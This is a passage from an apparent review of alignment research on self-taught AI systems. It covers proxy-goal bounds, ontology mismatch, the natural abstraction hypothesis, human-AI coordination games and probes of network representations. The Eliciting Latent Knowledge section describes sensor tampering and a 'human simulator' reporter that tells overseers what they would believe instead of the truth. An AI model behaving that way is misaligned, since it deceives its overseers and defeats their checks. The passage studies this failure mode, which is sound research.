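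Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world into something people would hardly recognise. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

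bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The factor 1/p appears because any safe outcome the designer picks in advance will probably be unattainable, so the goal must correctly rank a long list of alternatives.

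The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a million, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, however, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem does not determine how rare safe outcomes are in practice.

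The paper changes the earlier picture by showing that a proxy can include everything people care about and still fail if it is too crude, and that the danger comes from competence, since random behaviour is safe in this model. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy carrying very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only gently and stays close to its starting policy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Developers of language models often do something similar by keeping a model near its pretrained version, which serves as an anchor policy (one learned from human data that limits how far later training can drift). A system that starts from scratch has no such anchor, so staying near its starting policy means staying near random behaviour.

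The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values instead have a generative structure, which could let an AI predict a person's other values from a limited sample. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the bound would probably stay very large. They assume that the designer fixes the goal in advance, which leaves open what happens if the agent keeps learning what people want, as Silver and Sutton propose with rewards that users can adjust. They also do not cover systems that stop learning once released.

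### When the system's concepts do not match ours

In the cases so far, a designer who thought of the flowers could add them to the goal. Doing so requires the system to have an internal variable that corresponds to flowers.

An ontology here is the set of states and objects a system uses to model its environment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis as what happens when an agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning because the agent has replaced its ontology. Suppose programmers define an agent's goal as keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense. The programmers could instead define the goal by what the agent's sensors receive, which doesn't change with the ontology. De Blanc finds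 this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal. Suppose U assigns a utility to each state of the old ontology, and a map φ sends each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to several with probabilities. Applying φ and then U gives a utility for every new state. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as closely as possible.

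De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs matched each old end with the corresponding new end and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the cell next to that end, the map would have given the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, which also seems sensible. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical when there are many.

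It also needs the new model to contain the relevant distinction in some form. Suppose the old ontology separates standing flowers from crushed ones, and the new one is a value-equivalent model that does not. Any map between them can then only send each new state to a fixed mixture of standing and crushed flowers, so the translated utility is the same whether the robot avoids the flower bed or flattens it.

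De Blanc's agent begins with an ontology that its programmers wrote, but a self-taught system never had one, so the only "old ontology" is in people's heads. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to say what an AI should learn. People care about other people, trees and cars, none of which they perceive directly. These are latent variables, which people infer from their senses using their own models of the world. Yet people care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, although they will never find out.

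Wentworth gives an example of how learning from people's judgements can go wrong. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some worlds a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the person notices it only if mass graves appear in the news pictures. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings that go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to predict the consequences. Some actions may also not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's model.

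The AI's predictions may therefore be wrong if it uses the human model of the world, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things people value may have no counterpart there. It is unclear, for example, what the AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A reply published below the essay points out that people often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and have ways of dealing with it. The reply suggests that the AI should learn how people would, on reflection, want such cases handled. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on information about people, which a self-taught system lacks.

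### Asking the system what it has worked out

People might also question the system directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor uses camera images and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show. A search then looks for plans whose predicted video people like. Some plans might look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must have information about the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show the tampering.

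Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal variables and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and nobody can provide the right answers for those cases. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

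Ontology identification is the part of this problem that involves finding how the predictor's variables correspond to human ones. This is sometimes easy. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, and a person thinks only about where the diamond is, a program can search the points for the diamond. It would be harder with a system that made long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without any variable for what an individual person wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that people would not recognise as abstractions.

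Training may not find the translator even if it favours simple reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows. Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

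These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method, in which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often real reporters would mislead. Christiano and colleagues saw many unexplored approaches and were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. A self-taught predictor that has never seen human data gives a reporter no ready-made model of human reasoning to use, which seems to make the simulator harder to learn. But the predictor's concepts may also be further from ours, which would make translation harder. A probe trained on human labels is a simple reporter, so it can be ambiguous in the same way.

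### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of this trouble would disappear if different learners ended up with the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that they do. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effect on anything across the room depends on a few numbers such as temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, much of the physical world is like this. A short summary of an object captures nearly everything about it that matters far away, and human concepts such as "tree", "car" and "pencil" are summaries of this kind. Many kinds of learning system should therefore arrive at similar high-level concepts, including concepts of the things people value.

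There are good reasons to take this seriously. Wentworth notes in a talk that science could hardly work if short summaries were not often sufficient. People can also learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if every grouping of things were an equally likely meaning. Finally, information relevant to many distant things is likely to be useful whatever the goal. For example, a self-taught driving system and a human driver have different goals, but both need to know where the other cars are.

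The hypothesis predicts that separate training runs of self-taught systems, and even different kinds of network, should develop variables for the same objects. A probe should also need only a few labelled examples to find a human concept inside these systems. As systems become more capable, their concepts should move closer to ours, at least where they face the same world as we do. An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's abstractions instead. If a pedestrian there is a small box that moves slowly, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the agent to learn a richer concept. Similarity between systems trained on human text and photographs is also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because people had already organised that material by their own concepts.

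Commenters on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* raised several objections. One objection was that people with almost identical brains still form different concepts. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and the navigators struggled as much with maps drawn from above. Another commenter distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that there is a unique set of them, and argued that only the second would make alignment much easier. Another suggested that "tree" depends mainly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The same commenter added that when a full summary is too large for a mind to hold, what the mind keeps may depend on its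 values. This agrees with the results of Grimm and colleagues on models of limited size.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis does not require every mind to use every abstraction. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different versions of it. One may divide snow into seventeen kinds, but each kind is still unambiguous. If he is right, an AI is more likely to lack a human concept than to have a subtly distorted version of it, and a missing concept should be easier to detect. The example of the navigators fits this reply fairly well, since they and the anthropologists seem to have used different concepts for the same task.

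"Justice" is a harder case. Wentworth accepted a commenter's point that a concept becomes natural once influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict what happens. An AI that has to predict people would therefore have a reason to learn what they mean by justice, while an agent that has only met copies of itself would not. The hypothesis is most reassuring about physical objects and least reassuring about social concepts in systems that train without people. A later review, *Natural Abstractions*, supplies formal proofs for several of the theoretical results but criticises the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

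An AI system could share all human concepts and still lack human values. A self-taught driver, for example, might recognise pedestrians exactly as people do but have no reason to give them room. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces human values to the needs of organisms that must keep themselves alive, which AI systems do not share. It presents this as partly reassuring, because a system without such needs does not value its own survival or growth at others' expense. But the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such drive either, and it still ruins b because it can use the resources for a.

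Shared concepts would still help a lot, because a designer could then state a missing concern in a few words and expect the system to apply it correctly. But someone would have to state the missing concerns and conventions.

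## Experiments that pair self-taught agents with people

Researchers can test whether an agent lacks human concerns and conventions without knowing in advance which ones. They train the agent without human data, pair it with a new partner and measure how far the score falls. Most of these experiments use cooperative games, in which both players receive the same score, so an agent cannot make up for misunderstanding its partner by being the stronger player.

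### What each kind of partner shows

J(A,B) is the average score when agent A plays with agent B. Self-play training raises J(A,A), the score A gets with a copy of itself. A high J(A,A) means A has learned the task, but some of that score may depend on habits that only another copy of A would share.

Cross-play replaces the copy with an agent B that A has not trained with. Suppose A and B come from two runs of the same training method that differ only in their random starting points. J(A,A) and J(B,B) are both 200, but J(A,B) is 100. Each agent does well with its own copy, so the loss must come from arbitrary differences between the runs rather than from a lack of skill. If J(A,B) is also close to 200, the result is harder to interpret. The agents work well together, but perhaps only because the same reward or simulator gave both the same fault. For example, the self-taught drivers from five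 training runs did well together, but they might all have unsettled a human driver in the same way.

A human stand-in is a model of human behaviour, usually a network trained to imitate recorded games. Unlike volunteers, it can play thousands of games under identical conditions. A self-taught agent, A, may score badly with a stand-in, H, because H plays differently from A or because H plays worse. To separate the two causes, researchers train another agent, G, directly with H. Suppose A scores 200 with a copy of itself and 90 with H, while G scores 160 with H. Even G, which has practised with H, falls 40 points short of 200, so roughly 40 points of A's 110-point loss are due to H's limited skill. The other 70 come from the mismatch between A and H.

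Playing with live people is the real test of an agent, but it also gives the noisiest results, because people differ from one another and learn during the game. A person who works out an agent's odd habits can raise the joint score by accommodating them, and researchers then can't tell from the score how much of the adapting the person did.

### Overcooked

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone.

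The team recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games per kitchen, split the recordings into two sets, and trained an imitation model on each. They used the first model as a training partner and held back the second to stand in for a person during the tests. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and an agent that learned by trial and error with the first model.

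The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. With that partner, they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with a human model did much better and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the stand-in itself, so the stand-in's limited skill explains only part of the other agents' drop in score.

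Carroll and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes that its opponent will play perfectly and expects 3 points, so a human mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it relies on its partner to choose the best option. If the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns to rely on a partner as competent as itself, which is a separate problem from not knowing the partner's conventions.

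In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-taught agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction for any given part of the task. The direction of travel is a convention in the strict sense. People had no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. While a person was filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand waiting for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot.

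The fault also occurs outside neural networks. A planning program that calculated near-optimal moves for both cooks did badly with the stand-in too, largely because its plans depended on its partner moving as efficiently as possible. A planner given an exact model of the stand-in did much better. However, a planner that used the first human model to predict the second often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing, so a slightly wrong model of a person can be worse than no model.

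Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants online for the test with live people. Each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both self-taught types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population agents).

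That result depends somewhat on which games are counted. Many participants knew that their partner was an AI and spent the game getting in its way, apparently to see what would happen. The team left out 41 games, mostly for reasons like this. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues report that the effect with people was "not as strong as in simulation". They suspect that people adapt, which their simulated stand-in could not do. In the cramped kitchen, the self-taught agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else. This adaptation mainly helps the agents with the strangest habits, so it narrows the difference in score without making those agents any better at accommodating people.

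### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Varying a self-taught agent's training partners can make it more flexible. A method called fictitious co-play does this without human data. Many separate pairs of agents first learn by self-play. The final agent then trains with all of them, including their earlier, less skilled versions, and has to work out from each partner's behaviour how to cooperate with it.

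In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran fictitious co-play with a large pool of partners and tested it with the original Overcooked stand-ins in three of the kitchens. It scored 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as the best earlier results they could find. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from a lack of variety in training. Carroll and colleagues had written that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

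Yu and colleagues then found a failure that this kind of variety does not fix. They designed a kitchen with two possible orders, three-onion soup and three-tomato soup. The tomatoes were further away, so cooking onion soup was the best way to score. Every partner in the training pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the final agent. When it played with someone who was putting tomatoes in the pot, it added onions, which made a mixed soup worth nothing.

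The agent lacked a human priority, which cross-play is less likely to expose than a missing convention. Cross-play can expose a private convention, such as a preferred direction around the kitchen, because separate runs may settle on different ones. But tomato soup is worse by the official score, so every run learns to make onion soup. Cross-play between the runs would probably have gone smoothly, and adding more runs to the pool would only have added more agents that make onion soup. The agent also had complete information about the kitchen, including where the tomatoes were, but nothing in its training had given it a reason to act on a partner's preference for them.

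The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, hidden-utility self-play, gives some of the training partners private tastes. Such a partner maximises

R(s,a₁,a₂) = w₁φ₁(s,a₁,a₂) + w₂φ₂(s,a₁,a₂) + …

where each φ counts one kind of event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, when the two cooks take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s. The weights w are random. A large weight on tomatoes produces a partner who loves them, and a negative weight produces one who avoids them. The agent that trains alongside this partner still earns the official reward and never sees the weights. Yu and colleagues keep the partners whose behaviour differs most and combine them with an equal number who pursue the official score. The final agent trains with this mixed pool of 36.

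They also prove that for any fixed strategy a person might follow, some hidden reward makes that strategy part of an equilibrium. In principle, the method can therefore produce training partners that follow any such strategy, but the proof does not cover people who change their strategy in response to the agent.

The largest improvement came with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. The new agent scored 277.9 on average, while three agents trained with pools of partners that had no private preferences scored between 15.6 and 23.3. With a less extreme scripted partner, which spent half its time trying to deliver soup, the new agent scored 234.6 and the others scored between 165 and 180.

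Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent put a wrong ingredient into a pot that already held tomatoes 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 times for the other agents. It correctly added a tomato 1.41 times on average, while the others never did. When people preferred onions, the new agent still performed about as well as the others, scoring 340 compared with their 325 to 344.

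Spoiled soups were much rarer with live people than the scripted test might suggest. Even the worst agent averaged less than one wrong ingredient for every two games. But the volunteers in this part of the study had been told to score as high as possible, which discourages people from acting on a preference for tomatoes. Before that, they had played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the new agent. Yu and colleagues treat these opinions as their main measure because the official score doesn't reward respecting a preference.

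Their method uses no records of human play, but it does use human knowledge, because somebody has to list the events that a partner might care about. Yu and colleagues name this as a limitation. If the list had covered only onions and dishes, no choice of weights could have produced a partner with a direct liking for tomatoes. The list is a small human-centred component, but the designer still has to think of everything that might matter.

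### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy usually has seven players, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they can form alliances only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this version entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders to choose from in a turn, so DORA samples promising ones, tries small local changes to them and computes an approximate equilibrium among the best candidates. Its networks then learn to predict the results of that calculation.

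The team first trained DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. This is a zero-sum game, so the choice between equilibria should not matter. Several of the variant's best human players accepted an invitation to play DORA, with unlimited practice games. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. A program that the team trained specifically to exploit DORA still beat it in about 90% of games, because the guarantee for zero-sum games covers only self-play that has fully converged.

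For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If both agents were equally good, the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%. One of the opponents was SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
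| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA's 11.0% against SearchBot could mean that it is a slightly weaker player, but SearchBot's 1.1% against DORA makes DORA look much stronger. These readings are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the programs are incompatible. However, they also differ in training method and training data, and either difference might contribute to the scores.

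The matches between the two DORA runs matter most because they rule out these explanations. Both agents were trained by the same method, without human data. If one were stronger, it would score above 14.3% among six copies of the other, but each scored well below that. A population of identical agents has evidently settled on ways of working together that a newcomer has not learned, however skilled it is. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of two players who attack a third. One has to attack while the other supports, and the support fails unless it matches the attack exactly. Either way of dividing the roles works well among players who expect it.

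DORA's poor results against SearchBot therefore don't necessarily mean that human play is poor or that DORA is weak. If an agent does badly with another agent trained the same way, there is no particular reason to expect it to do well with people. This evidence is limited, because there were only two DORA runs and no live person took part in the seven-player games. DORA also had some success against human-like play. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human games, compared with SearchBot's 49.4%. A similar kind of training that started with networks that had already learned from human games produced an agent that scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

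### Hanabi and off-belief learning

A drop in score shows that two players are mismatched, but not which convention is responsible. The card game Hanabi makes the cause easier to examine. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team loses a life when a played card does not fit on a stack, and the game ends when it loses a third. The highest possible score is 25.

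Because hints are scarce, good players use each one to convey more than its literal content. Agents trained by self-play do this too, but not always in a way that people can follow. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play. A human partner would take "red" as information about which cards were red.

Off-belief learning, a training method introduced in 2021, avoids such private codes. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) explains how it works. When an agent estimates which cards it holds, it assumes that all past actions came from a fixed base policy, whatever policy its partner actually used. At level 1, the base policy acts at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the agent infers almost nothing from which hint was chosen and relies on the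 hint's content. The agent still assumes that future play will be sensible, so it has a reason to give useful hints.

Level 2 repeats the training with the level-1 agent as the base policy. If level 1 tends to point out cards that are ready to play, level 2 can treat a hint as a sign that the card is playable, even if the hint gave only its colour. Each later level builds on the one before it in the same way. The conventions develop step by step from literal meaning and depend less on the accidents of a particular training run.

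The released agents, which run from level 1 to level 5, show that self-taught agents can be broadly compatible with one another. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) paired agents of different levels, using five separately trained versions of each. Pairs from levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points. Level 1 was less compatible. In a separate set of games, it scored 21.09 with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5. Right after a colour hint from a level-1 partner, 13.3% of level 5's plays failed, compared with 0.8% when the hint came from another level-5 agent. Level 5 seems to have treated these hints as signals to play, but level-1 agents do not use them that way.

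### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues developed a measure of how much meaning players get from hints beyond the literal content. For each card that a player puts down, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only what the hints literally said and which cards are visible. The convention gap is

average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

For example, suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, with a number from 2 to 5. After subtracting the visible copies, eight possible cards remain, and three of them would fit on a stack, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If only 10% of plays like this actually failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

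Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap is zero if the deck is properly shuffled, the player has no outside information, and the partner's choice of action conveys nothing beyond its literal content. A lasting gap in a fair game therefore means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. This extra information need not come from a convention in the full sense, since a partner who simply prefers to point out playable cards also creates a gap.

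They applied the measure to the off-belief agents and to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

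Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1. People go further in the same direction but score lower than level 5, averaging 18.52 points to its 24.16. An agent can therefore outscore most people while making less use of implied meaning than they do.

In the follow-up by Fukushima and Puphal, people and agents look alike in the most common situations. When players put down a card straight after a colour hint that pointed to it, the gap is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. Across the conventions that both groups use, people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

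The human advantage is concentrated in cases where a player receives a hint about one card and then plays another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest case, a player responds to a colour hint about one card by immediately playing another that has never been hinted at. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should fail, but only 5.7% of the 193 that people made did. The pattern matches a convention known as the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand. Level 5 almost never attempts such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express them, because a hint can carry only the meaning that the base policy gave it. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to call for another, the next level would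 have no such meaning to learn from.

These people did not work out the finesse during play. The hanab.live community publishes a written system of conventions and teaches it to new players. Even pairs who were almost strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, presumably because both had already learned the system. The experiment therefore compares self-taught agents with people trained in a community's conventions. Casual players might well have a smaller gap than level 5, and many of them would understand a finesse no better than the agent does. But this also makes the finesse a good example of a convention that agents fail to discover in self-play and that people learn by reading.

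Players may lose surprisingly few points when they are missing one convention. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from making the plays that contributed most to their gap. The losses from blocking eight types of play one at a time added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lost 1.84 points. When the researchers blocked one type of play, the agents often conveyed the same meaning in another way, such as by playing the card a turn later. A test that removes or checks a single convention can therefore underestimate how much the players depend on having several.

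*The Convention Gap* also includes games in which people played with one of three hand-written, rather than self-taught, programs. These games show how a mismatch affects the human players. The researchers who collected them assigned a program to each game at random. With a program called Full, which chooses and interprets hints by reasoning about intentions, 14.4% of the people's plays failed. With Outer, which gives informative hints without such reasoning, 34.4% failed, although the predicted failure rates were similar (38.5% for Full and 40.6% for Outer).

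The results are most striking for cards that no hint had touched. When people played such cards with a human partner, 22.3% of the plays failed, far below the predicted 68.5%. With a program as partner, 84.3% failed, above the predicted 72.2%. One explanation is that people read meaning into the program's hints where there was none, much as level 5 did with level 1. Two participants made more than half of all the human plays with the programs, but there were still more failures than predicted when Fukushima and colleagues allowed for differences between participants.

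### How far to trust a human stand-in

Since tests with live people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly rely on stand-ins. The most careful attempt to build them for Hanabi is the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025). They began by training networks to imitate people in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Pure imitation copes badly with situations that the recordings do not cover, so the team continued with self-play while holding the stand-in close to the imitation. The quantity that training reduces is

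(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × Σₐ πᵢ(a) ln [πᵢ(a) / π(a)]

Here πᵢ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy takes action a, π(a) is the same probability for the stand-in, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the imitation acts as an anchor policy. The sum is zero when the two policies agree. If the imitation takes two actions equally often while the stand-in takes one of them 99% of the time, the sum is about 1.6. It grows without limit as the stand-in's probability of taking an action that people use approaches zero. But training averages this penalty over all situations, so a convention that comes up in only a few plays out of a hundred has little influence on the average.

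Dizdarević and colleagues check the stand-ins by pairing them with the pure imitation models, measuring how well they predict human moves in games held back from training, and comparing statistics such as how readily players give hints. They report that the stand-ins play better than pure imitation and still behave like people. They keep the stand-ins on their own server, where other researchers register an experiment in advance and then play 1,000 games. This prevents anyone from tuning an agent to the quirks of a particular stand-in, which is a danger when a whole field uses the same few models.

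All these checks compare the stand-ins with records of people playing with other people, so they provide little evidence of how a person would react to an unfamiliar AI. The stand-ins take account of earlier moves in a game and can respond to surprising ones, but their networks stay fixed, so they cannot get used to a strange partner over many games as a person might. The stand-ins also learned from a single community whose members follow the same published conventions, so an agent that does well with them is suited to players on hanab.live but perhaps not to a family playing Hanabi for the first time.

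The errors can go in either direction. In the first Overcooked study, the stand-in could not adapt, so it exaggerated how badly self-taught agents would do with people. In Hanabi, the opposite error is possible. Fukushima and Puphal trained imitation models on human games and found that the models kept the conventions people share with the off-belief agents but lost distinctively human ones, such as the finesse. A self-taught agent would look more compatible with these models than with the people they imitate.

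Stand-ins seem more reliable for ranking methods than for measuring how well an agent will do with people. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the agent trained with a human model did best with both the stand-in and live participants. But stand-ins can also miss differences between methods. Yu and colleagues found that the Overcooked stand-ins reproduce only a narrow range of what people do in those kitchens. With these stand-ins, hidden-utility self-play scored no better than its best rival in two of three kitchens. In one of those two, it scored significantly higher than its rivals with live people, partly because it was better at passing onions across the counter. The stand-ins had also learned only from kitchens where onions were the sole ingredient, so tests with them could not have shown what the agents did to a partner's tomato soup.

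## Examinations of learned representations and searches for their gaps

The Overcooked agent that spoiled its partner's tomato soup may have failed to represent what the partner was making, or it may have represented this but not used it when choosing its actions. These faults need different repairs. Researchers cannot tell them apart from the agent's score, but they can try to do so by examining its network's internal variables. They can also search for situations in which a system fails, which may uncover a gap that nobody thought to look for.

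### How probes work and how they mislead

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A probe takes one of these lists, z, and tries to predict a variable c that people have labelled, such as whether a chess king is in check. The usual probe is just a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) is as close as possible to c on labelled examples, while the network itself stays fixed. Researchers then test the probe on new examples. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if it predicts c well, the network has probably done most of the computation.

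A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. If c is easy to calculate from the input, a probe can often read it from a network with random weights, because the random layers scramble the input but usually leave enough information to recover c. A careful study therefore compares the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one and on the raw input.

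A variable that a probe can read may have no effect on what the system does. A delivery robot with a camera might carry information about the condition of flowers along its route through many layers because nothing in its training removed it. One way to check is to shift the activations along the direction the probe found, from "standing" to "crushed", and see whether the robot chooses a different route.

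*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes another check, for models that generate chess moves. An adversary plays the legal move after which the board position decoded by a probe is least accurate. If the model relies on that decoded position to choose its moves, it should make more illegal moves against this adversary than against an opponent who plays random legal moves. If it does not, the probe has probably found something the model hardly uses.

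A failed probe is just as ambiguous, because the network may store the variable in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

Othello is a board game in which a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves from the list of moves so far. It never saw a board. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so they reflected the rules of Othello and no human habits of play. (The games were not quite the network's own data either, since its predictions had no influence on them.)

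Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used weighted sums misclassified about a fifth of the squares, which was only slightly better than with an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified fewer than 2%, so the information was there in some form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board from the point of view of the player about to move. When the researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", a weighted sum of the model's activations gave the correct state of nearly every square.

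A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose a probe computes am + bt + c and should give a positive number for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases require

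a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both, so a weighted sum of m and t gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe for m, by contrast, only has to read m.

Dividing the discs into "mine" and "theirs" suits the network's task because the same rule then applies to both colours. A move is legal if it traps a line of "their" discs between the new disc and one of "mine". The network also uses this representation to predict moves. When researchers altered its activations to represent a disc as belonging to the other player, its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

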